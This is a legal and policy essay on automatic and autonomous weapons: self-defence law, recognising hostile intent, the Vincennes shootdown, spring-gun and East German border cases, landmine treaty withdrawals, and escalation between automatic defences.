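Deeks, Lubell and Murray's *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018) was one of the first legal studies of automatic counterattack. It concentrated on cyberattacks. They argued that for an automatic reply to be lawful, programmers would have to write software that could classify the incoming operation as an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful interference, choose a type of response that the law allows for that category, and keep the response necessary and proportionate.

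They expected automatic replies to cyberattacks fairly soon, and thought that software able to judge proportionality might be only a matter of time. But they warned that legal rules are hard to turn into code. Lawyers and governments disagree about what necessity and proportionality mean, so a state that readily uses force would train its software on different examples from a more cautious one. There are also few training examples, because states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945.

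Another obstacle is that a state may not know who attacked it. Deeks and colleagues note that when a South Korean warship sank in 2010, South Korea took weeks to conclude that North Korea was responsible. They also imagine a harder case, in which software running on servers in one country causes fatal explosions in another. The host government denies responsibility but refuses to shut the servers down. The country under attack may want to fire a missile at the server farm without knowing who is behind the attack. The United States and Britain already claim a right to strike armed groups in countries that did not send them to attack, but they identify the group first.

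Deeks and colleagues recommend that an automatic reply do only the minimum needed to halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation, and that anything more be left to political and military leaders. This rule is sensible because it permits blocking hostile traffic or shooting down a missile, and perhaps briefly disabling the computer sending the traffic, but not a wider campaign.

Eight years later, Roscini reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks AI could help governments estimate the effects of a strike or find alternatives to force, but he doubts that programmers can translate reasonableness into code. This is partly because, he says, AI systems cannot reason abstractly, a claim for which he cites a 2019 report. That claim is outdated, since current language models can write a competent memo on whether a strike is necessary. A better objection is that there is no agreed set of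 right answers to test the models against. Roscini also worries that if AI gets better at forecasting, governments will claim a right to strike earlier. But a forecast that an attack is 90 per cent likely next year doesn't make the attack imminent, and there would be plenty of time for diplomacy.

### Whether the legal decision comes at activation

Kleczkowska argues that whether the use of an autonomous weapon is lawful depends mainly on how people programmed it and whether they activated it in the right circumstances, because the machine only carries out their choices. On this view, a captain who switches on an automatic mode has already made the legal decision, much as someone who lays a minefield has.

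Kleczkowska also reports the opposite view, taken by Human Rights Watch, that the proportionality of an attack depends on conditions when it happens, not when engineers designed the weapon or commanders deployed it. Roscini's account of the law supports this view, since he says necessity and proportionality apply for as long as the defensive action lasts.

The disagreement matters much less for interception than for counterattack. Suppose a captain enables both in the morning and a ceasefire begins at noon. If a missile approaches at two o'clock, shooting it down is still necessary, and the captain could have known that in the morning. But if a single rocket lands nearby, the captain could not have judged in advance whether firing back was necessary, and doing so automatically could restart the war over something a frightened or badly informed soldier did.

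Leys proposes two safeguards for weapons that may lose contact with their commanders. One is a simple signal, sent over a backup radio, that indicates whether the war is still going on. The other is a timer that restricts what the weapon may do after a period without contact. For example, a submersible that receives no communications for 72 hours would stop hunting enemy ships and fire only in self-defence. Both safeguards would reduce the risk of a weapon acting on outdated permission, though 72 hours is a long time for it to keep hunting ships after a war has ended.

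Kleczkowska's conclusions are more cautious than her main claim. She accepts that designers cannot foresee every situation, so even a properly activated weapon may break the rules. She would not let autonomous weapons strike first, because the rules on anticipatory self-defence are too vague to program.

### Can software recognise hostile intent?

A missile flying towards a ship is a hostile act. Hostile intent is harder to establish, because the attack has not begun. The Sanremo handbook, a widely used guide to writing rules of engagement, lists signs of it such as aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, coming within weapon range and illuminating a target with radar. Software can detect most of these signs, and could add them up and fire when the total passed a set threshold.

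Each sign also has innocent explanations, and aggressive ones that stop short of an attack. An aircraft may fly towards a ship to identify it, and a fishing boat may come within range on its way home. Deeks and colleagues point out that governments sometimes prepare openly for war to frighten a rival, with no plan to attack.

A radar lock is probably the best candidate for an automatic rule. A missile battery often tracks its target with a special radar just before it fires, and Leys cites the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's view that a pilot who detects such a lock may treat the attack as already under way. But in December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of pointing its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft, which South Korea denied. Nobody fired, but if the aircraft had carried a weapon that fired automatically when it detected a radar lock, two American allies might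 have shot at each other.

The American rules make programming harder still, because under them "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. This definition leaves useful room for a commander's judgement, but it doesn't include a number that a programmer could use as a threshold.

Crews normally test another vessel's intent by calling it on the radio and changing course to see whether it follows, and they may fire warning shots. A program could carry out these steps too, but silence would be weak evidence of hostile intent, because the other crew may be listening on a different frequency or may not realise that the warning is for them.

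A program may reasonably sort contacts and show the crew which ones look threatening. It may also fire at an object that is almost certainly a missile, since that is a response to a hostile act. It should not fire at a crewed boat or aircraft on the basis of its movements alone, because whoever is steering may intend to turn away, in which case there is no attack to defend against.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

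On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The airliner was climbing inside a commercial air corridor at about 380 knots and sending a civilian transponder code. Aegis recorded all of this correctly. But a crew member reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because the ship's IFF equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up a different aircraft. In the last minutes, sailors called out that the plane was descending and speeding up. Captain Will Rogers believed a fighter was about to attack and approved the shot.

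Leys uses the accident as a warning about computer glitches and says the crew relied on reports from Aegis. The US Navy's investigation attributed the accident mostly to human error. It concluded that under stress, some of the crew had unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. The equipment also contributed, because the large displays did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from small screens and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. Later analysts added that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and that its old number had passed to another aircraft, which really was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about that other aircraft.

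A narrow automatic rule would probably have spared the airliner, because a gun or missile system set to fire only at fast objects just above the waves would have ignored a jet climbing past 12,000 feet. Software that counted signs of hostile intent might have made the same mistake as the crew. The plane had come from an airfield that fighters used, was flying towards the ship during a battle, and had not answered repeated warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive.

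The United States told the Security Council that its forces had acted in self-defence. Between states, that claim is doubtful if there was no attack. The Court called the necessity requirement "strict and objective" in *Oil Platforms*, and Leys finds little support for the idea that a reasonable mistake makes the use of force lawful. The Vincennes may have had grounds to fire at the gunboats, but the airliner was not attacking anyone.

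Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in May 1989, relying mainly on treaties that protect civil aviation. In February 1996, before the Court had ruled, the two governments settled this and some other claims for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed. The United States expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability. Because of the settlement, the most important case of mistaken self-defence at sea produced no judgment on whether the mistake was an excuse.

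### Who answers for an automatic mistake

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. International law already attributes the actions of a state's armed forces to the state, even when they exceed their orders. Deeks and her colleagues argue that a state cannot escape this responsibility by claiming that it could not foresee what its algorithm would do. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, would go further and treat any future weapon that can change its own rules of operation much like an organ of the state. The Asser Institute's *New publication* (2022) reports her view that existing military AI raises no unique problems of state responsibility.

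Kleczkowska allows an exception for a "fatal mistake" or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the weapon's data. This exception is too generous, because it could excuse many of the accidents victims would want compensation for.

Leys points out that governments may have good reasons to blame the machine. If both sides can blame a shot on a technical fault, neither has to retaliate to save face. A state might also argue that hackers controlled the weapon and that the state itself therefore never used force. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapon caused without accepting moral blame. The 1996 settlement worked in a similar way, though it took nearly eight years.

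Commanders are harder to hold criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a captain who reasonably trusted a faulty system may have had neither. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta examines the even more basic problem of whether the person who launched the weapon or the weapon itself performs the physical act. For current ship defences, the person is the better answer, because officers choose the settings and switch the system on. A navy can also discipline an officer who leaves a gun in automatic mode beside an airway, even if no court would call it a war crime. The captain of USS Gettysburg, for example, lost his command.

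Designers have the most protection, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed on flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims that arise from combat. Manufacturers can also often defend themselves by showing that they followed the government's specifications and warned it of known dangers. They therefore have less reason than a carmaker to fix a confusing display.

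It would at least be useful to record who approved each automatic setting, when, and on what information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing technical standards can show that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes registering every system to an identified legal person. The paper is mostly about commercial software, though its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. A navy needs such registration less than a company does, because it already has a chain of command.

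### Whether an uncrewed ship may defend itself

The right of self-defence belongs to the state, so an uncrewed ship has no right of its own. Its owner may still use force to protect it in some cases. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court left open the possibility that an attack on one military vessel could justify self-defence, and it did not say that anyone had to be aboard.

It is less clear whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. Some lawyers think a crew ashore could meet this requirement. If not, the vessel may still be government property that other states must not seize or attack. This protection does not determine how much force its owner may use.

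Leys argues that if an attack threatens only a machine and firing back would endanger people, proportionality may require the machine to hold its fire. Some experts disagree, or at least start from a different premise. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that an attack on property can be an armed attack. President Trump drew a distinction similar to Leys's after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019. He said he had called off a strike that might have killed 150 people because it would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

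Leys proposes a stricter rule for a swarm of cheap drones, under which the swarm should take the first hit before it fires back, unless people are in danger. If a missile would destroy 5 to 10 per cent of the drones, the owner can accept that loss while finding out whether the attack is real. The rule makes much less sense for a single large vessel that one missile could sink. That vessel should be allowed to intercept the missile, since this normally endangers nobody, but the case for letting it fire automatically at the crewed ship that launched the missile is weak.

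The owner of an uncrewed ship has much stronger grounds for firing at an attacker if people depend on the ship. For example, it may carry the interceptors that protect a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard, who would be exposed if an enemy sank the uncrewed ship. But the software on the uncrewed ship would have to determine whether the destroyer still needed those interceptors.

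## Unattended weapons against people who cross a line

A gun or a mine on a border fires at people, usually on foot, who may have done nothing except cross a line. The argument for letting it fire by itself has three steps:

1. A guard may sometimes shoot an intruder.
2. Whatever a guard may do in person, the guard may also do with a device.
3. The device fires only at people the guard could have shot.

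If all three are true, an army does the intruder no wrong by leaving the device to fire. Courts have dealt with versions of this argument for about two hundred years, because landowners used to make it about poachers and thieves.

### Spring guns

A spring gun is a loaded firearm with a wire tied to its trigger, so that it fires when someone walks into the wire or opens a door attached to it. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), after thieves had taken more than £20 worth of flowers and roots from a walled garden, the owner set a spring gun there with wires across the paths about 15 inches above the ground, and put up no notice. Bird, who was nineteen according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, went in after an escaped peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee.

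The English court found for Bird. One of the judges, Burrough, said that the owner, if he had been there, could not even have taken Bird into custody, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". The lack of notice also mattered, because English courts had held that a trespasser who knew about the guns could not recover damages. Parliament had banned most spring guns in 1827, too late to cover Bird's injury.

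The best-known American case is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but Bertha persuaded him to lower it to the legs. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed part of his shin bone. He pleaded guilty to larceny and received a $50 fine and a suspended jail term. A jury later ordered the Brineys to pay him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award.

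The court relied partly on section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. In the second edition, this section protects the owner of a deadly device only if the intrusion was in fact one that the owner could lawfully have stopped with deadly force in person. American common law therefore lets owners delegate force to a device, but only force they could lawfully have used themselves. The Brineys lost because the law does not allow an owner to maim someone to protect property such as jars. The trial judge had told the jury that a spring gun could be justified against someone who was endangering life or committing a violent felony.

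The words "in fact" make the rule stricter for devices than for people. A homeowner who shoots a harmless intruder may have a defence if he reasonably but wrongly believed that the intruder was about to kill him. The owner of a spring gun that shoots the same intruder has no such defence, because he was not there to form that belief, so he bears the risk of any mistaken shooting.

Those mistakes were common. The Iowa court listed earlier cases in which spring guns had killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe-repair shop and a boy at the window of a chili stand. Under the Restatement passage it quoted, an owner who has no right to shoot a trespasser does not gain one by posting a warning sign.

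Justice Larson dissented. He thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure intruders or only to frighten them, and he worried about owners with valuable property to protect. His point about intent helps an army very little, since it can hardly claim that it installed a machine gun only to frighten people. Iowa has since gone further than the court. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun capable of causing serious injury, with no exception for violent intruders. A ban without exceptions makes sense when nobody can check beforehand whom the gun will hit.

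### What a better sensor can fix

*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) applies the Katko case to machines that guard buildings, and the comparison works for borders too. A spring gun fires when its wire is moved, but an armed sensor such as South Korea's SGR-A1 has cameras, so its software might have recognised the policeman's uniform or detected that Bird had no weapon. A better sensor makes the device less likely to shoot someone the guard could not lawfully have shot.

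But a guard's right to shoot also depends on what happens during the encounter, and it usually ends if the intruder stops when warned. Some of these guns already give warnings through a loudspeaker, but interpreting the response is much harder. The intruder may be deaf, may not know the language or may freeze in terror, and someone carrying a child can't raise both arms. People also surrender by dropping a rifle, lying down or waving a shirt, and software trained to look only for raised arms may treat all of these as a refusal.

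Designers could make the gun wait when the reply is unclear, but if it can wait, there is usually time to call a person.

Mercy raises a different problem, because the argument uses a guard's permission to shoot to justify a device that will always shoot. Suppose guards could lawfully shoot 100 of the people who cross a border in some year, but they shoot only 20, because the others look frightened or very young. A device that fires whenever a guard lawfully could would shoot all 100, five times as many, without ever exceeding the guard's authority. Programmers could add exceptions, such as for anyone who is running away, but they would have to anticipate the reasons for sparing someone, which guards mostly find on the spot.

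It is possible to expect too much of human mercy, though. Guards can have orders that leave no room for it.

### The East German fence

About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. To stop this emigration, the government built the Berlin Wall and laid mines along the border with West Germany. From the early 1970s it also fixed SM-70s to the border fence, cone-shaped charges that blasted steel fragments along the fence when someone disturbed a wire. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, including people shot by guards, while a private working group counted 938.

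After reunification, German courts convicted three East German leaders of intentional homicide: Fritz Streletz, a deputy defence minister; Heinz Kessler, the defence minister; and Egon Krenz, the last communist head of the ruling party. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had not been crimes when they committed them, but the court unanimously rejected the complaint in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

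Much of the Court's reasoning rests on East Germany's own law. Under its statutes, guards could fire only to stop a serious crime or to arrest someone they strongly suspected of one. Guards also had to preserve life where possible and give first aid to the wounded. An unarmed twenty-year-old with a ladder was not committing a serious crime as the criminal code defined it. The Court held that the mines and "automatic-fire systems" flagrantly infringed rights in the East German constitution because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect". It held the same of the orders to "annihilate" people who crossed. The practice also violated the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which East Germany had ratified in 1974. The leaders could not defend themselves by citing a practice they had created in defiance of their own laws.

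This is Burrough's principle applied to a state, because the devices killed people whom no guard could lawfully have shot. The Court did not have to consider a device that fires only at armed attackers, since the victims threatened nobody. It also condemned the devices and the orders together. The judgment is therefore very strong authority against tripwires and mines on a peacetime border, but weaker against an automatic gun that can tell armed attackers from other people, if one can be built.

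The case against Kessler and Streletz also helps show who is responsible for an unattended weapon. Mines caused five of the seven deaths for which the courts convicted Kessler, and the courts could convict him without identifying the soldier who laid each mine. Kessler and Streletz were responsible because they sat on the council whose decisions were the basis for the border orders, and they knew that people had died as a result.

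Guards caused the other two deaths. In December 1984 they shot Michael-Horst Schmidt in the back as he climbed the Wall. They gave him no first aid, and he bled to death before he reached hospital two hours later. Their superiors congratulated them and regretted only that they had used so much ammunition. Replacing a device with a person protects an intruder only if that person is free to hold fire. East Germany had stopped using mines and automatic-fire systems at the border by about the time Schmidt died, but it kept the guards' orders in place until 1989.

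### The right to life at a border

The Strasbourg judges also considered Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It permits lethal force only when "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape from lawful detention, and lawfully putting down a riot. Preventing a border crossing is not one of these purposes, so a guard may not shoot a smuggler who just keeps walking, though he may shoot one who opens fire.

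*McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) shows how strict the "absolutely necessary" test is. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, believing that they were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed, had no detonator, and had left no bomb in the car. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, but found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. It reasoned that the authorities could have stopped the three at the border and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and that the soldiers had shown an "automatic recourse to lethal force".

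The judges examined the conduct of those who planned the operation as well as those who fired. With an automatic gun, they could examine only the planning, because no soldier at the scene forms a belief about the threat. A government would have to show that it had allowed for the software's mistakes and that no less dangerous method would have worked. That would be very hard to show at a quiet border, where an operator could usually have made the decision instead.

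The European Convention on Human Rights binds Finland, Poland and the Baltic states. South Korea and Israel are not parties to it, but both have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids states to take life arbitrarily.

In an armed conflict the guard may also shoot enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat, and the European Convention lets states depart from Article 2 for deaths that result from "lawful acts of war". This considerably strengthens the argument for automatic fire, because most of the people a device detects during an invasion may be lawful targets. But soldiers must spare civilians and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Recognising surrender is one of the tasks for which sensors are least suited, and a thermal image of a man crawling towards the fence gives little indication of whether he is wounded or hiding.

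### Mines and the Ottawa Convention

The anti-personnel mine is the oldest automatic border defence. It needs only a pressure plate or a wire, and it can work for decades. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans producing, storing, transferring or using anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. The ban does not apply if a soldier sees who is there and fires the same charge by hand. The convention in effect requires a human decision before this type of weapon kills someone, and governments agreed to it long before negotiations about AI began. It probably does not cover a machine gun that fires automatically at anyone who walks past, because it defines a mine as a munition that explodes.

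Five members have now left the landmine ban treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, and Brussels Signal (2025) gave the dates for Finland and Poland as 10 January and 20 February 2026. All five cited the military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's decision mainly to a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. It finds that politics in Washington and Helsinki also played a part, as did Finland's population and economy.

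The five had a reason to leave before they knew whether they would need mines, because the convention does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. Ukraine tried to get around this in July 2025 by announcing that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members rejected the move.

Finland wants to buy a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026)). That is about €100 each, so the $200,000 South Korea expected to pay for one SGR-A1 would buy well over a thousand. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland together plan to make millions of mines. In the next few years, most new automatic weapons against people on Europe's borders will probably be mines that contain no AI.

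These states must still respect the right to life after leaving the Ottawa Convention. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs says in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) that the country's other obligations under international law still apply. Storing mines in a depot does not violate anyone's rights, but if Finland or Poland laid live mines along a quiet border, it would be using one of the weapons that the Strasbourg judges condemned in the East German case.

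Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These figures include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and the highest national toll came from Myanmar's civil war, so they are a poor guide to what a fenced and mapped Finnish minefield would do. They are better evidence of what happens after a war. Syria had 1,602 casualties, over 50 per cent more than the year before, as people returned home after the Assad government fell.

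An armed sensor is better than a mine in this respect because it stops working when it loses power. Some mines, called "non-persistent", also destroy or disarm themselves after a set time. The United States, which never joined the convention, decided in December 2025 to let its commanders choose where to use these mines. The time limit protects a farmer who returns years later, but the mine can still harm anyone who walks past before it expires.

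### The strongest case for armed barriers

A guard who challenges an intruder at a fence has to come within range of the intruder's rifle. Governments have a duty to protect the conscripts they send there, and Israel put remote guns on the Gaza fence largely to keep patrols out of ambushes. In an invasion, a country with few soldiers and a long border can use a belt of mines to delay the attackers while it mobilises, which may save towns behind the border as well as soldiers.

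Defenders of armed barriers can also answer the objection about innocent people. An army can fence both sides of a strip, put up signs in every local language and map each mine. The fences and signs make innocent people less likely to be inside. Katko's case suggests that the signs create no right to kill, but this answer doesn't depend on such a right.

That can make a large difference. In the earlier example, 1,000 people are near a fence and ten of them are armed attackers. A gun that fires at everyone shoots 99 harmless people for each attacker. If every life counts equally and every shot kills, the gun saves lives on balance only if each attacker would otherwise have killed more than 99 people. If fences and signs keep away all but ten of the harmless people, the same gun with the same software shoots one harmless person per attacker. It then saves lives on balance if each attacker would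 have killed more than one person.

Such a calculation doesn't make the shooting lawful in peacetime, and real strips are seldom so empty. Fences fall down, snow covers signs and floods move mines. Some people also enter because they have no choice. Since 2021 Belarus has steered migrants towards its borders with Poland and Lithuania, and someone being driven forward by Belarusian guards may understand the sign but be unable to turn back.

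Protecting soldiers' lives is a strong argument, but it mostly supports remote control, because an operator in a bunker is already safe from an intruder's rifle. Automatic fire protects soldiers further only when the link to the operator fails or when attackers come in too many places for the operators to handle. Both are likely in an invasion and rare otherwise. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest for a barrier that an army activates when an invasion begins, in an area that civilians have left, and switches off afterwards. An armed sensor could be switched off much more easily than an ordinary mine.

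### Firing at people and firing at objects

In May 2025, while it was still a member of the Ottawa Convention, Lithuania announced that it would lay anti-tank mines along its borders with Russia and Belarus to restrict an invader's movements (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia*). The convention allowed this because it does not cover mines that only a vehicle is meant to set off. Triggering an anti-tank mine usually takes far more than a person's weight, so someone on foot can normally step on one without setting it off.

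Many critics of autonomous weapons would make a similar distinction for software, and the Red Cross has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This makes practical sense because people, unlike missiles, can surrender or ask for asylum. Whether a soldier may shoot a person depends on what that person is doing and intends, and the answer can change in a second.

Some critics also argue that killing people violates their dignity when nobody has decided that they in particular should die. This argument has some force, but it would also count against shelling a wood, since the artillery crew kills people it has never seen. The argument from surrender is stronger because it doesn't depend on any view about machines and applies to a tripwire as much as to a neural network.

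A ban on targeting people would still allow weapons to attack objects with people inside. An anti-tank mine can destroy a tractor or a school bus, and a gun that may fire only at vehicles could kill a family in a van. A stricter rule would limit automatic fire to objects with nobody aboard. It would allow weapons to intercept missiles, shells and drones, but it would rule out anti-tank mines.

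## Deterrence and escalation between automatic defences

An automatic gun may save lives by deterring an attack. If both sides have such weapons, they may also turn a small mistake into a battle. We have little direct evidence for either effect, partly because there is no public record of two automatic defences firing at each other. The arguments rest mostly on simple models, wargames and reasoning about incentives.

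### The case for the Korean sentry

In 2015 Velez-Green argued that the SGR-A1, South Korea's armed border sensor, makes war less likely. Campaigners against autonomous weapons and the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns had warned that governments would fight more readily if they could send machines. Velez-Green replied that governments often start wars because they expect to win and to gain something, so a stronger defence makes attacking less attractive. Seoul is only 35 miles from the DMZ, where troops would have to hold off an invasion until reinforcements arrived. He thought a gun that never got tired or frightened, and did not have to wait for an overstretched operator, would help them do so.

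For this to work, the guns would have to deny North Korea easy gains, and the North would have to believe that the guns would fire. The benefit of exposing fewer South Korean soldiers would also have to outweigh any temptation to take more risks.

The guns would probably make small raids harder. They would matter much less in an invasion, because artillery could destroy a fixed gun from far beyond the gun's range. In 2023 Hamas disabled most of Israel's gun towers using only small drones and snipers. North Korea can also attack where guns on the land border can't stop it, as it did in November 2010 when it shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong.

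The threat of automatic fire is credible in that no officer can hesitate and hold it back. But it can deter only an adversary who knows about it, and the SGR-A1's manufacturer denied that the gun had an automatic mode. North Korea may have suspected that it had one anyway, but denying a capability makes it less effective as a threat.

It is also unclear whether South Korea had a credibility problem to solve. Hardly anyone doubts that its soldiers would shoot at an invading army. They are less certain to shoot in a small incident, because that might start a war, and the North may count on the South to hold back. Automatic fire would remove that doubt, but holding back is sometimes the right decision, as it was when the North Korean work party wandered over the line in June 2024.

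Replacing exposed soldiers with machines may remove one cause of escalation. In August 2015 mines maimed two South Korean soldiers on patrol in the DMZ, and about two weeks later the two Koreas exchanged artillery fire. If the mines had wrecked a robot instead, the South might have let the matter drop. The usual objection is that leaders take more risks when they have no soldiers to lose. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports a talk in which the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg called this a moral hazard and said that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

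That objection applies more to drones than to fixed guns, which cannot be used to invade. Velez-Green suggested that governments make this distinction official by declaring that their defensive robots will stay in one place and have a short range. He also wanted states to agree on ways to check this, though he accepted that a government could still build offensive robots in secret.

Velez-Green's argument is reasonable for a fixed, short-range gun that its owner openly declares, but it barely covers what happens if the gun makes a mistake. He conceded that an operator could probably disable a malfunctioning gun only after it had shot an innocent person. If that person was a North Korean soldier, North Korea or its software would then decide how to respond.

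### How two automatic systems could feed each other

Suppose side A strikes a first blow of size x, perhaps by accident. Side B's software answers any blow with one b times as large, and A's software answers with one a times as large. The successive blows are

x, bx, abx, ab²x, a²b²x, …

Each pair of responses multiplies the size by a·b, so the exchange dies out if a·b is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

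| a | b | a·b | Size of the blow after ten responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.2x |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11x |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.59x |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.28x |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

If each response takes two seconds, a sequence of ten takes 20 seconds, and a duty officer might take that long to work out what the first alarm meant.

The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured a or b for a real weapon and it isn't obvious how to compare a sunk boat with a dead sailor. But it shows how an exchange could grow even if both governments wanted restraint. Suppose each programs its software to inflict 90 per cent of the damage it suffered, but the software overestimates that damage by a quarter. The multiplier is 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125, and the tenth response is more than three times the size of the first blow. The multiplier also rises when several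 ships respond to the same blow. If ten ships each answer with a fifth of it, the fleet's multiplier is 2.

A side that only intercepts has a multiplier of about zero, because destroying a missile in flight gives the other side little to respond to. One side can produce this result, shown in the last row of the table, on its own. If A's software never fires back, the automatic exchange ends after B's first response, however aggressive B's software is, though B may still choose to attack again.

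Limiting the number of automatic responses works better than limiting the size of each one. Suppose the first blow has size x and each side answers with 1.2 times what it received. If neither side may exceed 2x, they reach that limit at the fourth response and keep hitting each other at that level until someone intervenes or the ammunition runs out. If each side's software may instead answer once and must then wait for a person, the blows are x, 1.2x and 1.44x, for a total of 3.64x.

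Velez-Green could fairly object that this leaves out deterrence, since the threat of return fire may prevent deliberate attacks, though not accidents. Suppose a border has four deliberate attacks and six accidents a year. If neither side fires back, they do 10x of damage, where x is the damage from one unanswered incident. If both sides have automatic return fire, limited to one response each, and this deters every deliberate attack, the six accidents still do about 22x. With 40 deliberate attacks and one accident, return fire would instead reduce the damage from 41x to 3.64x. The case for automatic return fire therefore depends on how common accidents are relative to attacks, and there are no good public figures on accidents.

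### The flash crash of 2010

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the risks people expect from military AI. The name alludes to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss.

American regulators traced the crash largely to one program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in those futures for five seconds, after which buyers came back and the price began to rise.

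The crash is evidence that automatic systems can amplify each other's actions without anyone intending it. Each program followed a rule that looked sensible when its owner tested it alone. Deception may also have played a part. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash. False radar signals could similarly contribute to escalation between two navies' automatic defences.

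The analogy is much weaker for stopping the process. The exchange could halt everyone's trading in the contract at once, but no authority can make two navies stop firing together. After the crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but the damage from a missile hit can't be reversed. The five-second pause worked partly because some traders wanted to buy at the low price. A battle has no equivalent of these buyers, and a side that pauses by itself may worry that the enemy will use the time to fire.

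An automatic defence can avoid that last problem by continuing to intercept while it pauses its return fire, so the pause reduces protection much less. The pause still weakens the defence if the launcher is about to fire again or the interceptors are running out.

### Wargames with uncrewed weapons

RAND published the best-known wargame on this subject in 2020. The players represented China, the United States and its allies in a future East Asian crisis, and all sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons. Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the main moves:

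1. During exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to be fully autonomous. China just watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.
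4. The allies sent aircraft and other forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some uncrewed aircraft.
5. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which intercepted some of them but suffered casualties and withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the moves Sasakawa describes suggest misunderstanding more clearly than speed as the cause. China seems to have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was fairly safe, while the allies eventually decided such attacks were intolerable. The only automatic defence in that account, aboard the ships in the first move, provoked no response.

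The RAND players used the autonomous settings to signal resolve, which lends some support to the idea that automatic modes can serve as a threat. China's indifference suggests such a signal is easy to ignore. RAND also found that escalation was least likely where people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely where machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. A crewed destroyer with automatic return fire would fit the second case. These findings are hypotheses to test further, since they come from a single game and different players might have stopped at the blockade.

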